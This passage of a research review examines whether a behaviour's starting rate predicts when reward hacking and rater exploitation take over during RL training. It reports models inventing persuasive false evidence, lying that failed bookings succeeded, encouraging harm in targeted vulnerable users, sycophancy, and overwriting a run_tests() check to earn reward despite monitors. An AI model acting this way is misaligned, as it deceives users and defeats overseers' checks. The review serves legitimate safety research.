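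Both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence for wrong answers. The starting model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of its arguments defended one option and then the other. The trained model argued for one side and invented evidence that reviewers believed. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the reviewer cited them as the reason for agreeing. In programming, the tangled program and at least one other wrong program from the trained model passed every test their reviewers wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

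Wen and colleagues also trained models on an accurate reward, given only for the correct answer or for a program that passed the full test suite. Reviewers judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning alone. The comparison is cleaner for programming, where the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. In question answering, the accurate reward did not depend on the argument, so the model had no reason to write persuasively, and reviewers often answered that they were unsure.

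### What the starting models' answers could have revealed

The false positive rates before training are the closest thing in this study to a starting rate. Wen and colleagues chose 200 of the 250 questions so that both models were right on half and wrong on the other half. Each rate therefore rests on about 100 wrong answers and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A starting rate as defined here is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong. If half of the starting model's answers to the passage questions were wrong, about one answer in five would be both wrong and approved, which is some 2,000 times as common as a behaviour at 1 in 10,000.

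These figures would have given a developer good reason to worry about the reward, since reviewers were accepting about two in five of the wrong arguments before any training had favoured persuasive ones. But the developer could not have predicted the outcome from the figures, because the same starting model led to a large rise in accepted errors under the two learned rewards and a much smaller one under the accurate reward.

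For programming, a much better measurement would have been easy to make. The rewarded mistakes are programs that pass the two simplest tests but fail the full suite. A computer can check both conditions, so it could count such programs among many thousands of samples without any human reviewer. Wen and colleagues already had samples from the starting model, because they ranked the tests by how many of its programs passed them. They don't report how many of these samples were rewarded mistakes, or how often the starting model used the particular tricks that worked after training. Some of those tricks may therefore have been rare even though approved mistakes in general were common.

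### Simulated users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies training in which the rater is the user, who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies are interested in training on such feedback because it is free and plentiful. Collecting it from real people over repeated rounds of training would have been expensive and, in some of the settings studied, unethical, so language models simulated the users.

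Training started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the assistant and proceeded in rounds. In each round, the assistant held one conversation from each of 160 new starting situations per environment. A second language model, told what kind of user it was playing, rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples without needing paired comparisons, then updated the assistant for the next round.

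In the first of four environments, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, and the assistant learned to give it. In the second, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of booking. In the third, users asked for advice about a risky act they were unsure of, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and similar ones emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

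Williams and colleagues measured the starting model's rate of problematic conversations in each environment and charted it next to the rate after training. They describe the starting model's conduct as "almost entirely" unproblematic, apart from some of its advice on risky acts. Political agreement was also high from the start. Ordinary sampling would therefore have given some warning in those two environments, but little in the therapy and booking environments. Even if none of 160 sampled conversations were problematic, the true rate could still be nearly 2%.

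The speed of learning is hard to explain if the model started out producing the harmful behaviour in full, but extremely rarely. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a sample of 160. Even across the therapy environment's 24 sub-environments, with 160 conversations from each, the chance is only about one in three per round. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO responds to small differences between acceptable answers. If slightly more indulgent replies earn slightly more approval, each round can start from a more indulgent model than the last. A forecast based only on counts of outright encouragement to steal would miss those early steps.

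The reward gap would have been much easier to detect. The prompt for the simulated booking user said that the user "doesn't like errors". A developer could have run Shapira and colleagues' gap test on a few dozen false confirmations and a few dozen honest error reports, using the simulated user to score them.

A forecast also depends on which behaviours the developer chooses to count. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. A forecast that covered only lies would have been correct about the lies but missed the steering.

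### A behaviour aimed at 2% of users

Few people seeking therapy would reward encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mix of users. As few as 2% were vulnerable users who rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded good advice. The assistant could tell the groups apart from short notes about each user's character. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and to behave properly with everyone else.

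The model could also target vulnerable users through a cue that did not mention vulnerability. In one version, half the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned that users who liked red would reward harm and users who liked blue would not. When the starting situations were identical, it had to distinguish the two groups using only the conversation, and did so imperfectly: 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with other users.

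Standard tests mostly missed these changes. The researchers used two sycophancy tests, each in several versions, one with 1,070 quiz questions and the other with 210 pieces of work for the model to comment on. They also used a toxicity test with 25 completions of each of 400 unfinished sentences. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training had rewarded harm, and when only 2% had, the scores no longer differed from the starting model's. More samples from the same tests would not have helped, because the tests did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores, but the harmful therapy conversations continued.

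A rate averaged over all users has the same weakness before training. Suppose the starting model encourages harm in 1 of every 200 conversations with vulnerable users and never with anyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average rate is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 4,000 ordinary conversations would include about 80 with vulnerable users, and there is a 67% chance that none of them would show the behaviour. If all 4,000 conversations were with vulnerable users, about 20 should show it.

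Averaging the reward is worse, because it can reverse the forecast. Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable rate harmful encouragement 3 points above good advice, and everyone else rates it 3 points below. A model that can tell the groups apart will adopt the behaviour with the 2% and drop it with everyone else. But the average reward gap is −2.88, so a forecast based on the average would be that the behaviour will die out.

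The average would also hide the problem during training. Even if every vulnerable user received harmful encouragement, it would appear in only 2% of conversations, so training would never reach onset if onset means that the behavior appears in half of all rollouts. Raising the probability of harmful encouragement from 1 in 200 to near certainty adds 5.3 nats of KL divergence on the affected prompts but only about 0.11 nats averaged over all prompts, so a drift penalty would do little to discourage it.

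Using separate rates and reward gaps for different groups of users would solve this if the developer knew how to group them. The favourite-colour result suggests grouping users by what they reward, since the model may not be using their apparent vulnerability as its cue. The problem is smaller with paid raters because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share.

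### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

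OpenAI already trained its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Suppose the main reward signal scores flattery 1 point below candour, and a new signal, user ratings, scores it 2 points above. With weights of 80% on the main signal and 20% on user ratings, flattery trails by 0.4 points overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it leads by 0.2. The starting model, and any rate measured on it, is the same in both cases, but training pushes it in opposite directions. A forecast therefore has to use the mixture of rewards planned for the run, and a developer who changes the weights has to redo the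 forecast.

Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. An A/B test gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their responses with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI's release process included no evaluation of sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related issues. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

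The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new training reward. If users reward flattery during training, they're likely to reward it in the test as well. Only judges who don't share the users' weakness for flattery could have exposed the problem, and the expert testers came closest to meeting that requirement.

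The episode is limited as evidence on forecasting. Neither statement gives a rate of sycophancy for any version of the model, so we can't check whether samples from the starting model would have predicted the change. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part" and does not report an experiment that removed them one at a time. The case does show that feedback from real users, who had no time limit or script set by researchers, can contribute to a change that a developer fails to catch before release.

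### Before-and-after measurements since 2025

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of rates before and after training. The researchers simulated an online shop where an assistant advises a customer who can see only prices. They told the assistant that the cheapest of three products had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left that information out. Each condition had 1,200 scenarios. A language model then classified the assistant's claims about the feature.

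When information about the feature was missing, the Llama-3-8B starting model claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases, compared with 84.5% after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had information showing that the feature was absent, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. The researchers measured the model's internal estimates of what was true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates did not become correspondingly less accurate, so the model's claims reflected them less closely after training.

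A hundred samples per condition would have been enough to estimate these starting rates. They would also have correctly predicted which false claim would be more common after training, since it was already the more common one before. With only two conditions, that is weak support for forecasting from rates. The size of the change is more informative. Under the ideal theory, training multiplies a behaviour's odds, so we can use the rates before and after training to calculate how much the behaviour was amplified in each study.

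| Study and behaviour | Before | After | Odds multiplied by | 1 in 10,000 after the same multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, wrong arguments approved (judgements of arguments) | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| Wen and colleagues, wrong arguments approved (Chatbot Arena) | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| Wen and colleagues, wrong programs approved | 29.6% | 47.9% | 2.2 | 0.02% |
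| Liang and colleagues, false claim, information missing | 20.9% | 84.5% | 21 | 0.2% |
| Liang and colleagues, false claim, feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 16 | 0.2% |

A behaviour that appears in 1 in 10,000 answers needs its odds multiplied by about 10,000 to reach half of all answers. None of these results comes near that. They show that training on approval makes a common form of rater exploitation more common, not that it makes a very rare one routine. The last column is not a forecast for rare tricks, because a trick that fools raters more reliably than the average mistake would have a larger reward gap and so a larger multiplier, and these studies pooled many tricks and prompts into each figure.

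Liang and colleagues also found that paltering (making literally true statements chosen to mislead) rose by 57.8% in the shop, but by only 7.9% in 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant and 4.1% on political questions. A general-purpose test would have greatly understated how much training changed the model's behavior on the training prompts. The labels are uncertain because people often disagreed about what counted as each form of misleading language, although the automated judge matched the majority view in 70 to 90% of cases.

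The trained models in that study came from *RLHS* (2025), which also tested a remedy. When evaluators rated the assistant immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, eventually below zero. When the ratings reflected how a purchase would turn out, the real value of purchases rose throughout training and the assistant admitted what it did not know. Better-informed ratings removed much of the advantage of misleading people, as in Wen and colleagues' comparison with an accurate reward.

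*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through the published training stages of open models. It measured how often models moved to a wrong answer under pressure from the user, on mathematics and medical questions. The rate was already high in the pretrained models and higher still in the final models of all three families, but it did not rise steadily. In the SmolLM3 family, it was 24.5% after mid-training and 53.4% after the next stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. On a separate test of social sycophancy, such as validating whatever the user feels, two of the measured forms rose sharply at supervised fine-tuning in every family. A developer who compared only the pretrained and final models might blame feedback training for changes that happened before it started.

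Researchers disagree about how sycophantic pretrained models are. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which compares 13 pretrained and post-trained checkpoints, notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which pretrained models seldom gave up a correct answer when the user merely challenged it, whereas post-trained models did. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found high rates in pretrained models, but it used a different test. Both results can be right if a model's starting rate of sycophancy depends on how the user applies pressure, which is another reason to measure that rate on the training run's own prompts.

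Varying the training and following the behaviour over time tests the reward's role more cleanly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 GRPO runs that emphasised or suppressed particular values, alongside a neutral run. After 1,000 steps, 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value scored above the neutral run on a seven-level scale of sycophancy, and all 20 that suppressed one scored below it. Most of the individual differences were within the margin of error, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance. The gap between the two groups grew during training, and no one could have predicted that from a single rate measured at the start.

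### Whether hurried and simulated raters exaggerate the effect

An obvious objection to Wen and colleagues' result is that reviewers had only three minutes to check an argument against a 5,000-token passage. They used all three minutes for both models. In programming, where they had 600 seconds, they spent an average of 540 on the starting model's programs and 558 on the trained model's. With an hour per answer, they would presumably have caught more mistakes.

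The time limit doesn't explain the rise, though, because it was the same before and after training. A few gullible reviewers don't explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the run, made more errors on the trained model's answers. The researchers had also screened out candidates who were careless or agreed with everything. One of the two reward models for question answering was trained on judgements from people with no time limit, and training against it still raised the share of accepted errors from 41.0% to 65.1%. The rise can therefore occur without hurried judgements in the training signal. It is unknown how many of those errors an unhurried reviewer would have accepted.

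The objection is stronger against Williams and colleagues, who instructed their simulated users to prefer the harmful answer. They concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful acts that leave the user pleased. They reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge and make no claim about how often it would. They add that the 2% result makes it less important how realistic the average user is, because a small minority who give this kind of feedback is enough to produce the behaviour. This second argument depends on whether the model can recognise that minority. When there were no notes and users differed only subtly, the model struggled to identify them from a single message but had no trouble after a second turn.

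A simulated user with fixed instructions supplies a large and consistent reward gap, so the training run shows how a model responds to such a gap. Forecasting also requires knowing how large the gap is among real users and how many of them share it, which has to come from real ratings. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the gap can be large enough to matter, but OpenAI has not published the ratings that would show its size.

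## Training runs with planted exploits and known starting rates

To test whether a behaviour's starting rate predicts anything, researchers need to be able to count the behaviour before training and at every step. Misleading answers are hard to count because someone has to judge whether each answer misled the rater. Several groups have instead planted an exploit that a program can recognise, such as a secretly rewarded word or a test that the model can overwrite. They can then compare the time until the exploit takes over with the time that theory predicts.

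### How long a rare behaviour takes to spread

Suppose a behaviour has probability *p* and earns Δ more reward on average than the other answers. It makes up half of all answers when its log-odds, *z* = log(*p*/(1−*p*)), reach zero. How long this takes depends on how quickly training raises *z*.

In the simplest case, each step adds the same amount, ηΔ, where η is the step size, so the wait is log((1−*p*)/*p*) divided by ηΔ. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this rule from the natural gradient, a version of gradient ascent that measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive it for updates with a KL penalty that keeps each new model close to the previous one.

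The plain policy gradient gives a much longer wait. The average reward rises with *z* at the rate *p*(1−*p*)Δ, which is a special case of a formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020): the gradient for an action is its probability times its advantage over the average. Log-odds therefore grow in proportion to *p* while *p* is small, because training can reinforce the behaviour only when the model produces it. Adding up the steps gives a wait of

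$$\frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}-\frac{p}{1-p}+2\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

For a rare behaviour this is close to 1/*p* divided by ηΔ.

GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation. If the behaviour earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1−*p*)), which is small when *p* is small, so dividing by it enlarges the update. Rad and colleagues' formula then gives a wait of about 2/√*p*, but it assumes groups large enough for their standard deviation to match the true one. A group of 16 usually contains no example of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 samples, and then the model learns nothing from the group. When one example does appear, a formula in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives it a weight of √15, or about 3.9, however rare the behaviour is. The average update toward the behaviour is therefore again proportional to *p*, and the wait grows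 roughly as 1/*p*.

| Training rule | Wait from 1 in 1,000 | Wait from 1 in 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds grow at a constant rate | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 |
| GRPO with very large groups | 63 | 2,000 | 32 |
| GRPO with groups of 16 | 270 | 258,000 | 960 |
| Plain policy gradient | 1,013 | 1,000,027 | 987 |

Each wait is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for a behaviour that earns a reward of 1 when all others earn 0. Step sizes are not equivalent under different rules, so only the ratios can be compared between rows.

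These are averages, and with few rollouts chance also matters. A group of *G* rollouts contains the behaviour at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. At 256 rollouts per step, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 rollouts first appears after four or five steps on average, and one that occurs in 1 in a million takes about 3,900 steps. So even if every update followed the constant-rate rule, finding a first example would still take time proportional to 1/*p*.

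With more than two kinds of answer, learning can start even more slowly. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) study models that are almost certain to give a mediocre answer at the start of training. Under the plain gradient, penalties on poor answers make the mediocre one more likely and can at first make the best answer rarer. They prove that a modified gradient, which gives more weight to surprising successes, moves the model away from the mediocre answer in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. A behaviour that becomes rarer early in training may therefore still take over later.

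The starting rate may also determine which of several exploits becomes dominant. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, if several kinds of answer earn the same reward, training converges on the one that was most common at the start. Under the constant-rate rule, their relative frequencies stay the same.

A language model fits none of these rules exactly. The same parameters produce all its answers, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others, and common optimisers rescale the gradient before applying it. Experiments are needed to find out which rule comes closest.

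### A secretly rewarded word

Prime Intellect asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps with batches of 128 answers. The experimenters chose the words by trial and error to cover a range of starting rates.

| Word | Starting rate | Probable count in 640 answers | 95% interval for the rate | First step with the word in half of answers |
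|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | 0.004–0.87% | after 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 0.04–1.1% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 0.10–1.4% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 0.75–2.9% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 5.9–10.2% | 11 |

The counts in the third column are inferred from the published rates, which are all multiples of 1/640, as they would be if they came from five batches of 128. If so, the three rarest words appeared once, twice and three times, and the intervals for their rates overlap so much that even their order is uncertain.

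The post says that above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saves three to five steps, and that below 1% the relationship "flattens". The table agrees with the first claim, showing a saving of three steps per doubling from "midnight" to "forgotten", but not with the second. The saving is about 15 steps per doubling from "ocean" to "midnight", and more than 55 from "Tuesday" to "copper", which is a single doubling. The relationship is flat only between "copper" and "ocean", which were seen two and three times. If the trend among the more common words had continued, "Tuesday" would have reached half of answers by about step 35. Instead, the wait grows faster as words get rarer, which fits the post's explanation that the search for a first example takes most of the time.

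Between "forgotten" and "Tuesday" the starting rate falls 50-fold and the wait rises a little more than ninefold. Constant growth in log-odds would have lengthened the wait 2.6 times, the square-root rule 8 times, and the plain policy gradient 39 times. The square-root rule fits best, but one run per word and such uncertain rates aren't enough to exclude the others. The choice of rule matters for rarer behaviours. Extrapolating from "Tuesday" to a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a wait of roughly 140 steps with constant log-odds growth, 400 with the square-root rule and 1,500 with the plain policy gradient. The post's conclusion that there is "no safe rarity threshold" also goes beyond its evidence, which covers nothing rarer than about 1 in 640.

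A second set of runs varied the legitimate task and used the same secret word, now "silver", throughout. The model had to write a short text that met a list of formal conditions, and its reward was its score on those conditions plus a bonus for using the word.

| Score on the legitimate task | How that score behaved | First step with "silver" in half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions must hold | stayed near 0 | 38 |
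| Only the easiest condition counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one condition is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all conditions | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven conditions | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

This fits Prime Intellect's point that the legitimate task can crowd out the exploit. When the model can't improve at the task or has already solved it, only the bonus is left to learn. Each configuration has one reported result, so gaps of a few steps could be chance, but the two runs with a task score that could still improve were the two slowest. In another run, the experimenters banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The ban kept the task score low, and "silver" spread further.

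Instructions changed the timing too. Telling the model not to write about metals brought "silver" forward from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 in a model with 3 billion parameters. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made the word more likely from the start. If so, a count taken with the same instruction would have shown the increase.

"Silver" rose from almost none to about half of answers in roughly 20 training steps. A developer who planned to watch the run and intervene would have had little time.

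### A test that the model can overwrite

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding environment where the exploit looks more like a developer's oversight. The prompt contains a programming problem and states that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. Nobody tells the model that it can replace this function by defining its own run_tests() in its answer, but if it does, a version that checks nothing earns full reward.

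Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of samples. Training used GRPO with 256 rollouts per step, 16 for each problem. In every run without a countermeasure, exploits outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model exploited the loophole on 79% of test problems.

This is a clear case of training making a very rare behaviour routine, and the behaviour was rare without any artificial suppression. But the starting rate is again less certain than it looks. The evaluation drew ten answers to each of 113 test problems, so a single exploit among the 1,130 answers would give a rate of 0.09%. If the reported rate does come from a single exploit, the 95% interval runs from 0.002% to 0.49%, and the first 80 steps would have contained anywhere from less than one exploit to about 100.

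The exploit was probably rarer than "Tuesday", yet it took over in a similar number of steps. The two set-ups differ in model, task, learning rate and definition of takeover, so a starting rate from one is little help to a developer predicting the timing of takeover in another.

### Forecasting the onset of coding exploits

Deng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether anyone can predict the timing. Their data cover 325 runs with 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Most runs use 992 programming problems with the loophole just described. To measure starting rates, the team sampled 1,024 answers to each problem, about a million in all.

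Even starting rates known this precisely did not determine when exploitation began. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a result consistent with this: among training checkpoints with equally low exploit rates, those that scored higher on a direct test for the precursors of an exploit began sustained exploitation sooner. The score crossed its threshold about 40 steps before the exploit rate crossed its own. Evidently, models with similar samples can differ in how close they are to sustained exploitation.

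SimHack, Deng and colleagues' simulator, adds the missing information by learning from other training runs. It leaves out the model's parameters and keeps three probabilities for each problem: a correct answer, an exploit, and anything else. The simulation starts from measured rates and repeats a short cycle. It picks the problems that the planned recipe would use at that step, draws a set of simulated rollouts according to the current probabilities, weights each by its reward relative to others for the same problem, and then updates the log-odds for every problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

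$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\delta_t + b_t)$$

where δ is how far training has moved the log-odds from their starting values and η follows the planned learning rate. *A* and *b* depend on the rollouts just drawn. Through *b*, an exploit on one problem can raise the odds of exploits on others, including problems on which the model has never produced one. The researchers fit these influences to real runs, then freeze them and simulate a new recipe many times to get a distribution of onset times.

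For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe. They then used it to predict onset in the larger model under eight recipes, each with ten real runs for comparison. The median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed medians was 0.85. One recipe, which used a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero, probably because neither the simulated nor the real runs reached onset and the scoring assigned both the last step. The average error for the other seven was 12.9%, which is still accurate.

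Deng and colleagues also report that SimHack beat a forecast based on five real runs of the target recipe, which had an error of 23.5%. That comparison favors SimHack because they split each recipe's ten runs in half and used one half to predict the other, so an unusually slow run that raises one half's median is missing from the other. For averages, this makes the real-run forecast's error exactly twice that of a forecaster who knew the ten-run average, and the effect should be similar for medians. SimHack did about as well as the variation between runs allowed. Its estimates of early onset, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, were only slightly better than those from the real runs.

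The method also uses less compute than training the larger model on every recipe, if there are at least three recipes to compare. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49, so three would take about 147.

In Deng and colleagues' runs, onset could come earlier with more rollouts per problem. This fits the finite-group calculation above, by which going from 16 to 64 rollouts should roughly double the early push on a rare exploit. But each step still used 16 problems, so that increase also quadrupled the number of answers sampled per step. Onset at an earlier step therefore may not mean onset after fewer sampled answers.

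The order of the problems had a large effect on onset. The common practice of starting with problems the model already solved led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard problems then pile up late in training, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the exploit. This resembles Prime Intellect's result with hopeless tasks, and Wong and colleagues likewise found that adding easier problems can reduce exploitation. Deng and colleagues designed four orders by hand, guided by SimHack. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy without exploits, measured before onset, was slightly higher.

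A second, smaller set of runs bears on which behaviours to count. Here the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for minimal code, and a program that passed only those examples earned full reward. In the starting model, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common, and programs that hard-coded the example answers were much rarer, but hard-coding took over during training. Both kinds earned the reward when they passed, so Rad and colleagues' rule that the most common rewarded answer wins would have predicted the wrong one. A plausible reason is that a model can hard-code answers on any problem, whereas a lucky bug on one problem doesn't help on the next. Training on raters' feedback could likewise favour a confident tone, which a model can use on every question, over a particular factual error that it can't reuse.

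To forecast rater exploitation with SimHack, a developer would need reference runs with the planned raters and prompts, plus a judge that could label the rollouts. This is possible with simulated raters, but with human raters the developer would have to pay for several training runs' worth of ratings before starting the forecast.

### Planted biases in a judge

The planted experiment closest to rater exploitation uses a language model with a known weakness as the grader, in place of a test program. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions. One judge scored the quality of each answer. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a single chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise, blessing phrases or a fixed format. Keeping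 the two scores separate let the researchers see when the bonus rose while quality stalled.

Six of the eight combinations of bias and task ended in exploitation. It began between steps 68 and 478, although the bonus was always the same size. Wang and colleagues date exploitation from the step when both the gap between the scores and the feature's share of high-scoring answers pass a threshold, so their times are not onset times in Deng and colleagues' sense. The model never learned to exploit blessing phrases in the instruction-following task or the fixed format in the health task. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that these features were too rare for the model to find in the time available.

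The timing did track whether the feature went together with good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers show the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

| Bias and task | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | step 478 |
| Particular words, health | 0.57 | step 460 |
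| Fixed format, instructions | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Particular words, instructions | 1.09 | step 116 |

In the two remaining health runs, which rewarded self-praise and blessing phrases, the odds ratios were 0.91 and 1.02, and exploitation began within 91 steps. Across all six runs, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the step at which exploitation began is −0.83. The reward gap explains this well. If the feature tends to appear in worse answers, the lower quality cancels part of the bonus, so the gap that training acts on is smaller than 0.5. The same words were rewarded in both tasks, yet exploitation began at step 116 in one and step 460 in the other, so a developer can't apply a gap measured on one kind of prompt to another.

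The other two environments from Wong and colleagues also resemble exploiting raters more closely than the coding environment does. In the medical one, half of the patients' leading questions suggest a wrong diagnosis, and the model can earn reward by agreeing. It already did so at a noticeable rate before training, as the models in the previous section did. In the other, the model writes short biographies and can earn reward by inventing details. The researchers trained a probe to recognise these inventions, and it caught 68% of those in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. A count of inventions in the starting model's answers could also miss some if its judge recognises only the kinds that are common before training.

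### From an exploit that always pays to one that sometimes does

A planted exploit earns its reward every time, but a misleading answer persuades only some raters, and honest answers win approval too. If raters approve 70% of misleading answers and 60% of honest ones, the reward gap is 0.1, compared with 1 for the exploits in the table of waits.

Without normalisation, the wait for the misleading answer is ten times as long as for the planted exploit, under either the constant-rate rule or the plain policy gradient. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 where nothing else earns reward, this gives a lone planted exploit a weight of 3.9. A lone misleading answer gets about +0.8 if the rater approves it and −1.2 if not, which averages to 0.20. Normalisation roughly doubles the misleading answer's average weight but quadruples the planted exploit's, so the misleading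 answer now takes about 20 times as long. With very large groups and a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, the factor would be about 245. Developers do not all use the same rule. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) notes that GRPO's division amplifies each update, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) discusses a variant that leaves it out.

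Wong and colleagues' exploit took 80 to 100 steps. It competed with honest solutions, because the model could solve about a fifth of the training problems honestly. On a problem with that success rate, a lone exploit's weight is about 1.9 instead of 3.9. A misleading answer with the same starting rate and a gap of 0.1 would therefore take 10 to 20 times as long, or about 800 to 2,000 steps. A 200-step experiment would probably have missed it, and a developer might have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was too rare to matter.

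A small gap also makes the early steps depend more on chance. At 1 in 10,000, a run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each produces about eight misleading answers. With these approval rates, there is an 81% chance that raters approve at least five of the eight, the number needed for their combined effect to make such answers more common. In about one run in five, training would start by making the misleading answer rarer even though raters prefer it. This never happens with a planted exploit, which is another reason to expect onset times to vary more with human raters.

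Under normalisation, the speed depends on the approval rate of honest answers as well as the size of the gap. If raters approve 12% of misleading answers and 2% of honest ones, the gap is still 0.1, but in groups of 16 the average weight of a misleading answer rises from 0.20 to 0.36.

In one of the coding runs, an exploit spread despite a monitor that was right 90% of the time, because honest attempts usually failed. The monitor withheld the reward for solving the problem from answers it flagged as exploits. The nine in ten exploits it caught still earned 0.5 points for correct formatting, and the rest earned 3.5, so exploits averaged 0.8. Most honest attempts earned only 0.5. A rater who sees through most misleading answers may likewise fail to stop them from spreading if honest answers to the same prompt almost always disappoint the rater.

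The long waits also depend on the behaviour being rare. Under GRPO with a gap of 0.1, the wait from a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 is about 1,500 times the wait from 1 in 5. This helps explain why the studies of human and simulated raters found large changes in short training runs. The misleading answers they counted were often common already, so even a modest preference among raters could reinforce them from the first step.

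## Behaviours that never appear in the starting model's samples

A developer who draws 4,000 answers and finds no example of a manipulation knows only that it is rare. If it occurred in 1 in 1,300 answers, a sample of 4,000 would contain at least one example about 95% of the time, so higher rates are unlikely. Lower rates remain possible, and some of those rates still matter because a long training run draws so many answers.

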